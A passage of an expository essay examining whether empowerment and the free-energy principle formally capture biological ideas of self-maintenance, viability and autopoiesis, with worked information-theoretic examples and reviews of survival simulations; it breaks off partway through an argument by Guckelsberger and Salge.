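# Empowerment and the free-energy principle as formal accounts of self-maintenance and viability

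## What a formal account of self-maintenance has to explain

Empowerment and the free-energy principle are two mathematical accounts of how a system can act to preserve itself. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what its sensors later register. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues proposed the free-energy principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain, and Friston later extended it to living things in general. It describes a system that persists as, in effect, gathering evidence for its own model of the world.

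Some supporters of empowerment and the free-energy principle claim that these formalisms capture what biologists and philosophers had said about life in words. Kirchhoff (2018), in *Autopoiesis, free energy, and the life–mind continuity thesis*, prefers the free-energy principle to the classical theory of autopoiesis, an influential account of what makes a system alive, and finds it continuous on several central issues with more recent theories that grew out of autopoiesis. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that an artificial agent which maximises its empowerment can meet requirements that other researchers drew from the study of living cells. If either claim is right, building the objective into a machine might give it a stake in its own survival. Judging these claims requires first understanding the older ideas.

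### A bacterium and a switched-off computer

Even when it isn't moving, a bacterium in pond water breaks down nutrients, pumps ions across its membrane, replaces worn proteins and repairs the membrane itself. If these processes stop permanently, the concentration differences across the membrane even out, the proteins decay without being replaced, and the cell disintegrates. A laptop, by contrast, can sit switched off in a drawer for a year and still be the same laptop when someone turns it on.

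The laptop decays too, as its battery swells and its contacts corrode. But running the laptop does nothing to slow that decay, whereas the bacterium's own activity holds back its decay. The bacterium, unlike the laptop, can therefore cease to be what it is merely by ceasing to act. Froese and Ziemke (2009) make the same point about robots in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, arguing that a robot remains the same system whether it is on or off, while a living being that ceases its operations is no longer a living being. They overstate the contrast somewhat. It holds for active cells, but some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no metabolism, much as a laptop remains a laptop while switched off.

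### Variables that have to stay within limits

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply without first knowing what life is. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) argued that matter and energy persist after an animal dies, so physics alone does not distinguish a live horse from a dead one. He therefore looked at particular variables. Shortening a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies.

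Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities that are closely tied to survival and to one another, so that a large change in one soon changes the others. When a rat's pulse falls to zero, its breathing soon stops, its temperature falls to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An observer can identify the essential variables by displacing each variable by a large amount and seeing whether the animal recovers or the deviation grows until the animal has turned into something very different. On this definition, an animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within given limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there.

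Ashby's model for such behaviour was homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for how a body keeps its internal conditions steady. The concentration of glucose in the blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls below roughly 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver turns stored glycogen into glucose, and the animal grows hungry. When it rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, the liver, muscles and skin take up glucose, and the kidneys pass some into the urine. Much of this regulation involves the world outside the body. A thirsty antelope has to search for a river, travel to it and find a way down to the water, whereas a fish only has to swallow. Ashby counted the antelope's whole journey as the same kind of process as the secretion of insulin.

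Both later formalisms use a picture that follows from this, in which each possible condition of the animal is a point in a space with one dimension for each variable. The animal is viable at a point if it can go on existing from there, and the viability boundary is the edge of the set of viable points. Viability therefore depends on what can happen next, which Ashby's limits on present values don't fully capture. A diver trapped under ice with an empty tank still has normal blood oxygen for a few seconds. Every essential variable is within its limits, but if no course of action can save the diver, the diver has already crossed the viability boundary.

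Di Paolo (2006), an admirer of Ashby's account, points out a weakness in it in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of lecture slides. He asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it was essential if it can. Ashby's theory of learning requires that this be possible. In what he called an ultrastable system, an essential variable that leaves its limits triggers changes in the parameters that govern the animal's behaviour, and these changes continue until the system finds a new equilibrium. If leaving the limits meant death, the animal would die before it could learn. An obvious fix is to have two sets of limits, with the changes triggered well inside the lethal one, but then the theory needs a separate account of how the system detects that it is nearing the lethal limit.

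A formal account of self-maintenance also has to explain why a regulated variable matters to the system that regulates it. Ashby used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor to show, correctly, that goal-seeking needs no vital ingredient, because any system with suitable feedback returns to its set point after a disturbance. But although a thermostat's set point matters to the householder, the thermostat's continued existence doesn't depend on it. A theory that treats a rat's temperature like the temperature of a thermostatically controlled bath therefore omits whatever makes the rat's temperature important to the rat.

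### Systems that produce themselves

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a candidate, which they called autopoiesis (self-production). The term, which they coined, refers to the organisation of a system that continually produces its own parts and boundary. Their definition, which *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) reproduces in full, describes the system as a network of processes that produce components. These components must continuously regenerate, through their interactions, the network that produced them. They must also make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

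The standard example of autopoiesis is a single cell. Its metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism from diffusing into the surrounding water. If either is removed, the other soon fails. A crystal growing in a solution also has a definite shape, forms without a designer and may last for centuries. But once formed, it does not go on making the processes that made it, so persistence alone is not autopoiesis. The cell's organisation, the pattern of relations among its processes, persists while its particular molecules are replaced.

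Maturana and Varela compared autopoiesis to homeostasis, with the system's own organisation as the variable it holds constant. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis is not a simple extension of Ashby's framework. The two rest on distinct and often incompatible assumptions, they argue, because autopoiesis entails self-production and intrinsic instability. Unlike a steam governor, which stays where it is when nobody disturbs it, a cell that does nothing falls apart even when undisturbed, so it has no resting state to return to.

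By the end of the 1970s, Varela was unhappy that people applied the term "autopoiesis" to social institutions, which do not manufacture their members as a cell manufactures lipids. He proposed a more general notion, organisational closure. A system is organisationally closed if its processes form a network in which each depends on others for its own production, and if together they make up a recognisable unit. "Closed" means that the dependencies from any process in the network lead back to that process. The system can still exchange material with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gives out waste. Froese and Ziemke say such a system has constitutive autonomy. Autopoiesis is the chemical case of organisational closure, and Varela counted the immune system and the nervous system as further cases. Later theorists narrowed the idea to closure among constraints, which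 are structures that channel a process without being used up by it.

### Precariousness and concern

The philosopher Hans Jonas approached the same feature of life by asking what distinguishes a living animal from a target-seeking torpedo, given that feedback steers both. Sensing and moving are not enough, he thought, because a feedback mechanism may be running or at rest and "in either state the machine exists". An organism exists only as long as it keeps going, and it can lose that existence. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism's form does not depend on any particular batch of matter, because matter passes through it, but it does depend on that passage never stopping.

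This condition is now usually called precariousness: a system is precarious if its parts or processes would run down without the system's own activity. Recent enactive definitions of autonomy explicitly include it alongside closure. Jonas drew on precariousness to argue that we impute concern to a thing that exists only by constant regeneration, and that the least it can be concerned about is continuing to exist. The step from precariousness to concern is the weakest in the whole tradition. Froese and Ziemke admit that it does not follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the resulting theory. A more modest reading is that precariousness supplies a standard, internal to the system, by which events are good or bad for it. This reading does not require supposing that a bacterium feels anything.

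### Telling better from worse before it is too late

Autopoiesis and precariousness give only a crude standard for what is good or bad for a system. A system either is autopoietic or it is not, so every event it survives counts as equally acceptable, and a fatal event leaves no system for the event to be bad for. The definition also does not require the system to detect that its condition is getting worse.

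In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose lecture slides raised the puzzle about essential variables, added the missing piece, which he called adaptivity. By his definition, an adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When those states are close enough to the viability boundary, the system distinguishes tendencies that carry it towards the boundary from tendencies that carry it away, and acts on the difference. It turns the first kind into the second, or at least shifts them in that direction, so that its future states do not reach the boundary still heading outwards.

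Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve falls to 10 units, and two such cells both have 14. One is losing a unit an hour and has four hours left, while the other is gaining. Measuring only their present reserves would not distinguish them. The first clause of Di Paolo's definition requires the system to respond differently in the two cases, so it must register the direction of change as well as the level. The second clause requires the failing cell to do something that slows or reverses the loss, such as swimming to find sugar. A cell with a thick wall and a large reserve might outlive both without doing either. It would be robust, but the definition would not count it as adaptive.

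The last of the biological ideas, sense-making, builds on adaptivity. It is the activity by which a precarious, adaptive system treats what it meets as better or worse for its own continuation. Sugar in water, for example, becomes food only when there is a bacterium whose metabolism can use it. Enactive agency is the agency of such a system, for which things matter because they bear on its continued existence. The term comes from the enactive approach in cognitive science, which Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched in 1991 and which traces minds back to the self-production of living bodies.

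### Two principles for artificial agents

Froese and Ziemke turned these ideas into two design principles for what they called enactive AI. The first, constitutive autonomy, requires a system to be able to generate its own identity as a system at some level of description. The second, adaptivity, requires it to be able to actively regulate its interactions with the environment in relation to a viability constraint. They treat both as necessary for sense-making but do not claim that the two together are sufficient for agency.

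Froese and Ziemke criticize the robotics of their day, which had moved from symbolic reasoning to robots with bodies, sensors and motors. Researchers commonly gave a robot a "value system" to evaluate its actions, but Froese and Ziemke argue that such values mean nothing to the robot. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but the labels are the designer's, and the robot's desire to drink is only a metaphor. In their view, adding a value system only makes the mapping from sensors to motors more complicated.

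They illustrate this with an example from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who had proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that satisfy a viability constraint. A robot that keeps moving about on a table without falling off would qualify. If the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table, then by this definition it stops being cognitive whenever it strays to the right. Yet nothing has changed for the robot, because the experimenter chose the constraint in both cases.

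This complaint cannot rest on a value's outside origin, since natural selection also installed a bacterium's taste for sugar. Froese and Ziemke seem to agree when they explain that autopoiesis classifies a system by what kind of system it is, whatever its history. Yet they also hold that an enactive agent's designer must not influence it directly and must instead arrange an environment from which the agent assembles itself. This requirement, which they call the hard problem of enactive AI, rules out both explicit design and artificial evolution. The two positions are in tension, because if present organisation is what counts, a machine that really did keep producing itself would have values of its own, however it was built. A better test of whether a value is the system's own is whether the system's continued existence depends on it.

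### The loop and its measurement

The mathematics starts from a simplified description of an agent called the perception-action loop. Guckelsberger and Salge divide the world into sensors S, actuators A, and the rest of the system, R. At each step, the state of R determines what the sensors register, the sensor reading guides the action, and the action and the current state of R determine the next state of R. For a bacterium, S might be the receptors on its surface, A the motors that turn its flagella, and R everything else.

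"Everything else" includes most of the bacterium. Its energy reserve and membrane are part of R, as is the pond water, and the loop carries information about them only to the extent that a sensor detects it. Guckelsberger and Salge let the modeller draw the line between agent and world anywhere. This makes the scheme very general, but it also means that the loop takes as given a boundary that a living cell has to make for itself.

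Two quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory measure what passes round the loop. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a coin with two heads has none. A fair die has about 2.6 bits, because it can land in more ways.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

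$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. If someone rolls a fair die and reports only that the result is even, three faces remain possible. The entropy falls from about 2.6 bits to about 1.6, so the report provides 1 bit of information. The same calculation applies to an agent's actions and sensor readings. If an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch on a lamp, its action and its next observation of the lamp share 1 bit of information when the lamp works and 0 bits when the bulb is dead.

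### Five questions for both accounts

Bits measure dependence between variables, and the formulas contain no term for life or death. Whether empowerment or free energy captures self-maintenance therefore depends on how each connects its quantities to the biology. We can test that connection with five questions drawn from the ideas above.

1. What does the system maintain? Ashby's answer was the values of certain variables, and Maturana and Varela's was an organisation whose parts come and go. The answers can diverge, since a corpse in a freezer has a very steady temperature.

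2. Does the quantity register distance from the viability boundary? It should change as the system gets into trouble, early enough to be of use. A quantity that stays level until the moment of death is no better than autopoiesis on its own, which is all or nothing.

3. Does a system that follows the objective move away from the boundary? A fuel gauge registers danger and does nothing about it. Di Paolo's second clause requires action that works, at least in some circumstances.

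4. Does the account explain how the system produces itself? A model may take the agent's body, sensors and boundary as given and still describe very well how the agent avoids harm. It would then be a theory of adaptivity with the self-production left out.

5. Does the value belong to the system or to its designer? The hunger input and the rule about the left half of the table are the cases to compare with. The test is whether anything changes for the system's own existence when the value goes unmet.

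The enactive tradition itself may have trouble with the fifth question. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) argues that organisational accounts, whether based on closure, self-determination or autonomy, cannot identify an ultimate beneficiary, the one for whose sake the activity takes place. It also argues that self-organising processes use up energy and material as fast as they can, and so tend to undermine the conditions they depend on. It proposes an alternative, teleodynamics, in which several such processes limit one another. If the objection is sound, a cell's closure shows that its parts depend on one another, but not that anything is good for the cell. A formalism that left the beneficiary unspecified would then have the same gap as the theory it was meant to capture.

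## How empowerment is computed and what it did for survival in simulation

Empowerment treats one part of the perception-action loop as a communication channel. The channel runs from an agent's actuators through the world to its later sensor readings, with the actions as messages and the sensors as the receiver. The 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, defines empowerment as the channel's Shannon capacity, the most information it can carry.

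Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure of a good position that designers would not have to rewrite for each new task. In the board game Othello, the number of moves available to a player is a good guide to the strength of the position. Their paper *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) extended the idea to living things. A high concentration of sugar lets a bacterium live longer and so reach more places, and money in the bank gives a person more opportunities.

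### The capacity of the channel

Suppose an agent carries out n actions in a row and then reads its sensors. The number n is the horizon. Let w be the state of the world at the start, Aⁿ the sequence of actions and S the sensor reading after the last of them. The agent's n-step empowerment is then

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(w) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid w)$$

and the mutual information inside the maximum is

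$$I = \sum_{a^n,\,s} p(a^n)\,p(s|a^n,w)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s|a^n,w)}{p(s|w)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of a reading after one sequence with its average probability over all sequences. If the choice of sequence makes no difference to the reading, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The agent's body and surroundings fix p(s|aⁿ,w), so only p(aⁿ), the probability that the agent picks each sequence, can vary. The formula uses the values of p(aⁿ) that give the largest result.

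To compute empowerment, a program first lists every action sequence and uses a model of the world to work out which readings each would produce. It then runs an iterative algorithm, which Richard Blahut published in 1972, to adjust the probabilities of the sequences until the information stops rising. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences at a horizon of 5 and almost ten million at a horizon of 10, and the program has to go through them for every state it scores.

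Empowerment measures potential influence because its formula takes a maximum. A robot that always drives north has no variation in its actions, so they share no information with its sensor readings, even if its wheels work well. Its empowerment is unaffected, because the formula replaces the robot's habits with the action probabilities that would carry the most information. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The actions then come from a random source that is independent of everything else, so they can correlate with later readings only by affecting them. This rules out misleading correlations, such as the one between carrying an umbrella and rain when a person takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark.

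Empowerment therefore scores the state an agent is in and does not predict what the agent will do. The action probabilities that achieve the capacity are used only to calculate that score. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, they differ from the probabilities that govern an empowerment-driven agent's behaviour.

The standard calculation is also open-loop, meaning that it fixes all n actions in advance, so the agent cannot react along the way. On a windy day, a driver who had to choose every turn of the wheel before setting off would have far less control over where the car ended up than one who could correct course. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, which lets the agent react and includes the whole path of states, not only the last one. Its value is never lower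 than the open-loop value.

Empowerment can guide behaviour only if it differs between states, so it must be calculated separately for each starting state. Klyubin and colleagues measured how much starting conditions can matter using a Sony AIBO robot dog lying on a desk. Every two seconds the robot tilted its head at random and then took a reading from a distance sensor in its head. They sometimes stood a book in front of it, which changed the effect of a tilt on the reading. Their estimates of empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits without information about the book and from 0.61 to 2.15 bits with it, depending on how finely they divided the tilts and readings.

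In a world without noise, computing empowerment reduces to counting the distinguishable readings an agent can bring about. Mutual information equals H(S) − H(S|Aⁿ), and the second term is zero when each action sequence always produces the same reading. Empowerment is then the maximum entropy of the reading, which occurs when all the possible readings are equally likely. If there are N of them, empowerment is log₂ N bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment in noisy worlds as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states the agent can bring about.

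### One robot in four conditions

A robot stands on a large tiled floor. Its sensor registers which tile it is on, and its four commands move it one tile north, south, east or west. With a horizon of 1, the four commands lead to four different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

A fault in the steering then makes the robot go north on the command "east" and south on the command "west". It still has four commands, but they lead to only two tiles, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the damaged robot also went the wrong way one time in ten, its empowerment would fall by about 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, to about 0.53 bits.

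Next, a mechanic repairs the steering, but the sensor fails and always gives the same reading. People in the room can see the robot move, but its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 because its own sensor gives only one reading. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on measures of this kind, makes the same point about a robot that pushes a box. If the robot's sensors cannot detect the box's location, pushing the box adds nothing to its empowerment.

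Finally, someone repairs the sensor and switches the robot off. Every command now leaves it on the same tile, so its empowerment is again 0. The blind robot had the same score but was still working, which is a problem for defining death as zero empowerment.

Empowerment increases with the horizon. The healthy robot can end up on nine different tiles after two moves and sixteen after three, which gives an empowerment of 3.2 and 4 bits. The number of possible move sequences grows much faster, from 4 for one move to 16 for two and 64 for three, but many of them end on the same tile. Klyubin and colleagues note that in such uniform surroundings empowerment grows only logarithmically with the horizon, and that it jumps when something new, such as a movable object, comes within reach.

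Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, where one move in five went in a random direction. They computed 3-step empowerment, and the values they plotted correspond to about 5 to 16 distinguishable outcomes. Empowerment was higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It was also higher near a waiting passenger than it would otherwise have been, because picking someone up is one more change the taxi can make.

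### From scores to choices

An absorbing state, one that no action can leave, always has zero empowerment. Every sequence of actions from it ends in the same state, so the probability of each sensor reading is the same whichever sequence the agent takes, and every logarithm in the formula is log 1, which is zero. This holds at any horizon, even if the sensor readings vary at random, because that variation does not depend on the actions.

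However, the model has to represent the ending as a state with no exit. When the taxi in Jung and colleagues' simulation delivered its passenger, the episode ended and the program returned the taxi to the centre of the grid with a new passenger to collect. This reset raised the empowerment of the squares around the destination because it gave the taxi outcomes it could not otherwise reach in three steps.

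States close to an absorbing state tend to have low empowerment as well, since many action sequences end in it and so count as one outcome. But "dead" is still a distinguishable outcome, so an agent whose next action decides whether it lives or dies has a 1-step empowerment of 1 bit, the same as an agent choosing between two safe rooms.

To turn scores into behaviour, Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, use a quantity they call expected empowerment. For each action a, the agent takes the states s′ that might follow and averages their empowerment, weighted by their probability:

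$$E(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\;\mathfrak{E}_n(s')$$

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected empowerment. Suppose one door leads to a room where its empowerment is 2 bits, and another leads to a room where it is 3 bits but kills the agent one time in ten. Death counts as 0 bits, with no further penalty, so the expected empowerment of the dangerous door is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 bits, and the agent goes through it.

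Klyubin and colleagues tried the same rule on a standard control problem, balancing a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The agent could push the cart either way with a force of 10 newtons. They computed 10-step empowerment from all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, with the pole's final angle as the only sensor reading. For a pole that started at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole was upright and declined as it leaned further. At a critical angle, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero because no sequence of pushes could then change where the pole ended up. An agent that always chose the push with the higher expected empowerment kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given it that goal.

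Empowerment reached zero while the pole was still in the air but could no longer be saved, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a formal counterpart of the viability boundary. But this result depended partly on the choice of sensor. A cart can still roll along the track after its pole has fallen, so empowerment would have stayed above zero if the sensor had also registered the cart's position. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including in the definition of empowerment a sensor that selects which parts of the future state count.

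### Three agents and one store of food

Guckelsberger and Polani tested the rule on three identical agents that compete for a shared resource they need to stay alive. The resource holds between 0 and 12 units. Each agent is dead, in need or satisfied, and on its turn it can consume 2 units or idle. An agent in need becomes satisfied if it consumes, but dies permanently if it idles or if fewer than 2 units are left. A satisfied agent stays satisfied if it consumes, and otherwise falls back to being in need.

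All three agents start in need and take turns for eight rounds. To survive, an agent must eat at least every second round. Guckelsberger and Polani call an agent greedy if it eats every round and parsimonious if it eats every second round. Each agent can sense its own condition and the level of the resource, but not the other agents.

To predict the result of an action, an agent has to assume something about what its peers will do before its next turn. Guckelsberger and Polani had the agents start by assuming either that their peers were greedy and always ate, or that they were parsimonious, modelled as eating with a probability of one half. When an outcome contradicted a prediction, the agent shifted the relevant probabilities by 0.1.

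They defined scarcity as the share of greedy demand that the supply cannot meet. For three agents, eight rounds and meals of 2 units, this is

$$\text{scarcity} = 1 - \frac{r_0 + 8\cdot 3\cdot g}{8\cdot 3\cdot 2}$$

where r₀ is the number of units at the start and g is the growth per turn. Three greedy agents would eat 48 units. A store that starts empty and grows by 2 units a turn supplies exactly that, so scarcity is 0. A store that starts with 12 units and grows by 1 a turn supplies 36, for a scarcity of 0.25. With 12 units at the start and no growth, scarcity is 0.75.

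In their first experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani mapped the empowerment of every combination of condition and resource level, for horizons from 1 to 10. At a scarcity of 0, there was enough for everyone. Agents that assumed greedy peers then had less empowerment the fuller the store was, because an agent that idled let the store fill towards its cap and lost access to the lower levels. With a horizon of 2 or more, these agents preferred to eat and headed for states with little left in the store. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, because an agent that underestimates its peers' appetite even slightly may find too little left for its next meal.

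At a scarcity of 0.25 the pattern reversed. The store could not recover once greedy peers had run it down, so a full store offered more outcomes than an empty one, and the agents became risk-averse. At the same scarcity, agents that assumed parsimonious peers had the most empowerment at an intermediate resource level. They followed a mixed strategy, eating while the store was well stocked and saving once it fell below a threshold. With a longer horizon they began to save earlier. The objective was the same in every case and contained no term for food or danger.

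The second experiment measured survival in 21,600 simulations, covering 27 levels of scarcity, horizons from 1 to 8 and both assumptions, with 50 repeats of each combination to average out random choices between tied actions. The share of agents still alive after eight rounds dropped suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47, whichever assumption they started with.

The starting conditions at this level make at least one death unavoidable, whatever strategy the agents follow. All three agents start hungry and need 6 units in the first round, but the store begins with 2 units and gains 1 a turn, so only 5 are available. The total supply is sufficient, because the store provides 26 units over the eight rounds and three parsimonious agents need only 24.

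At greater scarcities, the starting assumption had little effect on how many agents survived all eight rounds, but agents that assumed parsimonious peers had much higher survival rates after four. At a scarcity of 0.75, all of them were still alive at that point, even with a horizon of 1. The four-round figure makes this advantage look larger than it is. At 0.75, the store holds two meals for each agent and never grows. If all three agents eat in the first two rounds, they die in the fourth. If they skip a round between meals, they die in the fifth. Rationing therefore extends their lives by one round, and the difference looks larger because survival is counted at the end of the fourth round.

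Guckelsberger and Polani also reported the highest empowerment in any state. The model is deterministic when peers are greedy, so these figures convert directly into numbers of outcomes.

| Scarcity | Horizon | Highest empowerment, assuming greedy peers | Highest empowerment, assuming parsimonious peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 bits (8 outcomes) | 1.95 bits |
| 0 | 6 | 3.46 bits (11 outcomes) | 1.73 bits |
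| 0.25 | 4 | 3.32 bits (10 outcomes) | 2.14 bits |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 bits (8 outcomes) | 2.1 bits |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 bit (2 outcomes) | 1.81 bits |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0 bits (1 outcome) | 0.64 bits |

They conclude that the assumption that gave the agents more empowerment could also be expected to give them longer lives. The figures for 0.75 fit this conclusion. The others are harder to interpret because the parsimonious assumption includes a coin toss for each peer, and this noise lowers empowerment however much food there is.

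### When every path ends in the same place

At a scarcity of 0.75, an agent that expects greedy peers and has a horizon of 6 has zero empowerment in every state, even when it is satisfied and the store is full. This is because it predicts that it will be dead in six rounds whatever it does. A hungry agent will die if it idles, but death and the state it would reach by eating both have an empowerment of 0 bits, so the program picks between the two actions at random. Guckelsberger and Polani call such agents "helpless over the long term" and observe that they are sometimes suicidal.

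Short horizons can produce the same tie. For example, suppose a hungry agent with a horizon of 1 shares a store of 6 units, which does not grow, with two greedy peers. If the agent eats, its peers take the remaining 4 units, leaving it satisfied but with an empty store. It will be hungry again after its next turn whatever it does, so this state has an empowerment of 0 bits. If it idles, it dies at once, which also gives 0 bits. Eating therefore scores no higher than idling, even though it would keep the agent alive for two more rounds. At this scarcity, Guckelsberger and Polani found suicidal behaviour in agents with a horizon of 1 whenever the resource was below 7.

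The formula compares only the readings at the end of the horizon, so it gives the same value to dying now and dying five rounds from now. An empowered agent therefore has Di Paolo's adaptivity only while some path within its horizon avoids the viability boundary. Once no path does, the agent has no reason to delay its death, although in a less predictable world food might turn up in the few extra rounds.

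A longer horizon can therefore make an agent worse at surviving, contrary to what Klyubin and colleagues had led readers to expect. In their example, a predator lowers its empowerment in the short term by spending time and energy on a hunt, and only a long horizon includes the extra life it gains by catching the prey. The example is sound, but if the horizon is longer than the agent can possibly live, its actions no longer differ in empowerment. Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching the horizon to the possible survival time, but a designer would have to know that time in advance.

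Uncertainty about what their peers would do made the agents less prone to indifference. If peers may or may not eat, there is always some chance that food will be left, so empowerment shrinks towards zero gradually and the better state still scores higher. At a scarcity of 0.75, agents that assumed parsimonious peers and had horizons above 3 started to ration immediately. The hopelessness of the other agents came partly from wrongly predicting that their peers would go on eating for the whole horizon, when in a famine some peers would die and stop eating.

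Scoring the whole path, as the closed-loop version does, would remove some of the ties. An agent that is certain to die within six rounds can still choose when to eat its last two meals. These choices lead to distinguishable paths, so it would score higher than a dead agent. The change would not help the hungry agent with 6 units in front of it, because it has no effective choices left after its meal.

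The experiment shows that a rule that only counts options can lead agents to ration food and avoid death, but not that the rule is a good way to stay alive. Guckelsberger and Polani compared empowered agents only with one another, and in this world an agent that ate when hungry and idled when satisfied would have rationed at every level of scarcity. The empowered agents also knew exactly how their actions affected their own condition and the store. Jung and colleagues had earlier used agents that learned the dynamics from experience in problems such as pole-balancing, but those agents didn't need food.

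### Later tests with energy and starvation

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, compared empowerment with an objective of their own, the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows this principle maximises the variety of its future actions and states:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[h_0 + \gamma h_1 + \gamma^2 h_2 + \dots\right], \qquad h_k = \alpha H(\text{action}_k) + \beta H(\text{next state}_k)$$

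Here h_k is the score for step k. Its first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are in the state it has reached, and its second measures how varied the possible next states are after the chosen action. The weights α and β set their relative importance, and γ, a number just below 1, gives nearer steps more weight. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so it adds nothing to the sum. The sum runs over every step, so an agent that still has choices gains from each extra step of life, and dying in five steps is better than dying now. An occupancy agent therefore has a reason to delay death in many situations where an empowered agent is indifferent.

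Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed both kinds of agent in a simulated building of four rooms, each with a source of food in one corner. Every step used one unit of energy, and an agent died when it had none left. Agents with 5-step empowerment alternated endlessly between the middle of a room, where they could reach the most positions, and the food, which they returned to when their energy ran low. In a version of the pole-balancing problem in which the agent died if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees, empowered agents held the pole close to upright. This behaviour kept the agents alive, but the researchers count its predictability against empowerment because they were looking for variety.

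They also found that survival can depend on a small change in the objective. When they scored the agent by how evenly it spread its choices over whatever actions it had, a dead agent with one action scored as well as a living agent with nine, and the simulated agents died very quickly. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues on similar grounds that the survival instinct of occupancy agents is implicit in how the modeller divides the system into actions and states. This objection applies less to empowerment. Even if the modeller leaves a dead agent all nine commands, its empowerment is zero because none of them has any effect.

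Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated agents with an uncertain food supply. The agents live on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. Either source may be empty at any time, and an agent can find out only by going there. An agent holds at most 30 units of energy, loses 1 per step and gains 15 from a full source. Empowered agents with a horizon of 5 found one source and stayed close to it. Eating changes the agent's energy reading, so more outcomes are distinguishable near food than elsewhere.

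The second source was eight moves away, beyond the horizon. A horizon of 10 would have brought it within range, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that this would take too much computation. The objectives they compared with empowerment split into a value for the present step and a discounted value for the next, which let the program plan about 100 steps ahead. Empowerment does not split this way, so they compared it over a short horizon with the other objectives over a long one.

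The detailed survival analysis covers those rivals, occupancy agents and active inference agents. An active inference agent chooses plans by their expected free energy, and here the designers gave it a low preference for running out of energy. It lived for 539 steps on average when it chose its actions fairly randomly. When it nearly always took the best-scoring action, it lived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8 per cent of them on one food source. Occupancy agents moved between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for active inference agents with a similar lifespan.

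Whether the active inference agents tried to stay alive depended on the penalty for being dead, which the designers had to set. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to zero, all but the most deterministic agents ranked a nearly starved state above a well-fed one. Empowerment needs no such penalty, because a dead agent's actions change nothing and its empowerment is therefore zero. But death affects an empowered agent's choices only when it falls within the agent's horizon. In a larger world, where the nearest food was eight steps away, an agent with a horizon of 5 would start to respond to the danger of starving when it had about six steps of energy left, too late to reach the food.

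## The argument that an empowered agent maintains itself

In simulations, empowered agents often keep themselves alive, but any program with a sensible rule for when to eat can do the same. Guckelsberger and Salge made a stronger claim in a 2016 artificial life conference paper. They argued that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero maintains its own organisation, as a living cell does, and that an agent that maximises its empowerment is also adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. If they are right, such an agent meets both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements for an enactive agent.

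### From empowerment to organisational closure

The argument for constitutive autonomy, a system's capacity to generate its own identity, has six steps:

1. A precarious agent needs matter and energy from its surroundings. To get them, it must keep its ability to change the world and to sense it.
2. Empowerment measures this ability. It is never negative, and it is zero when the agent has no influence over the world it perceives.
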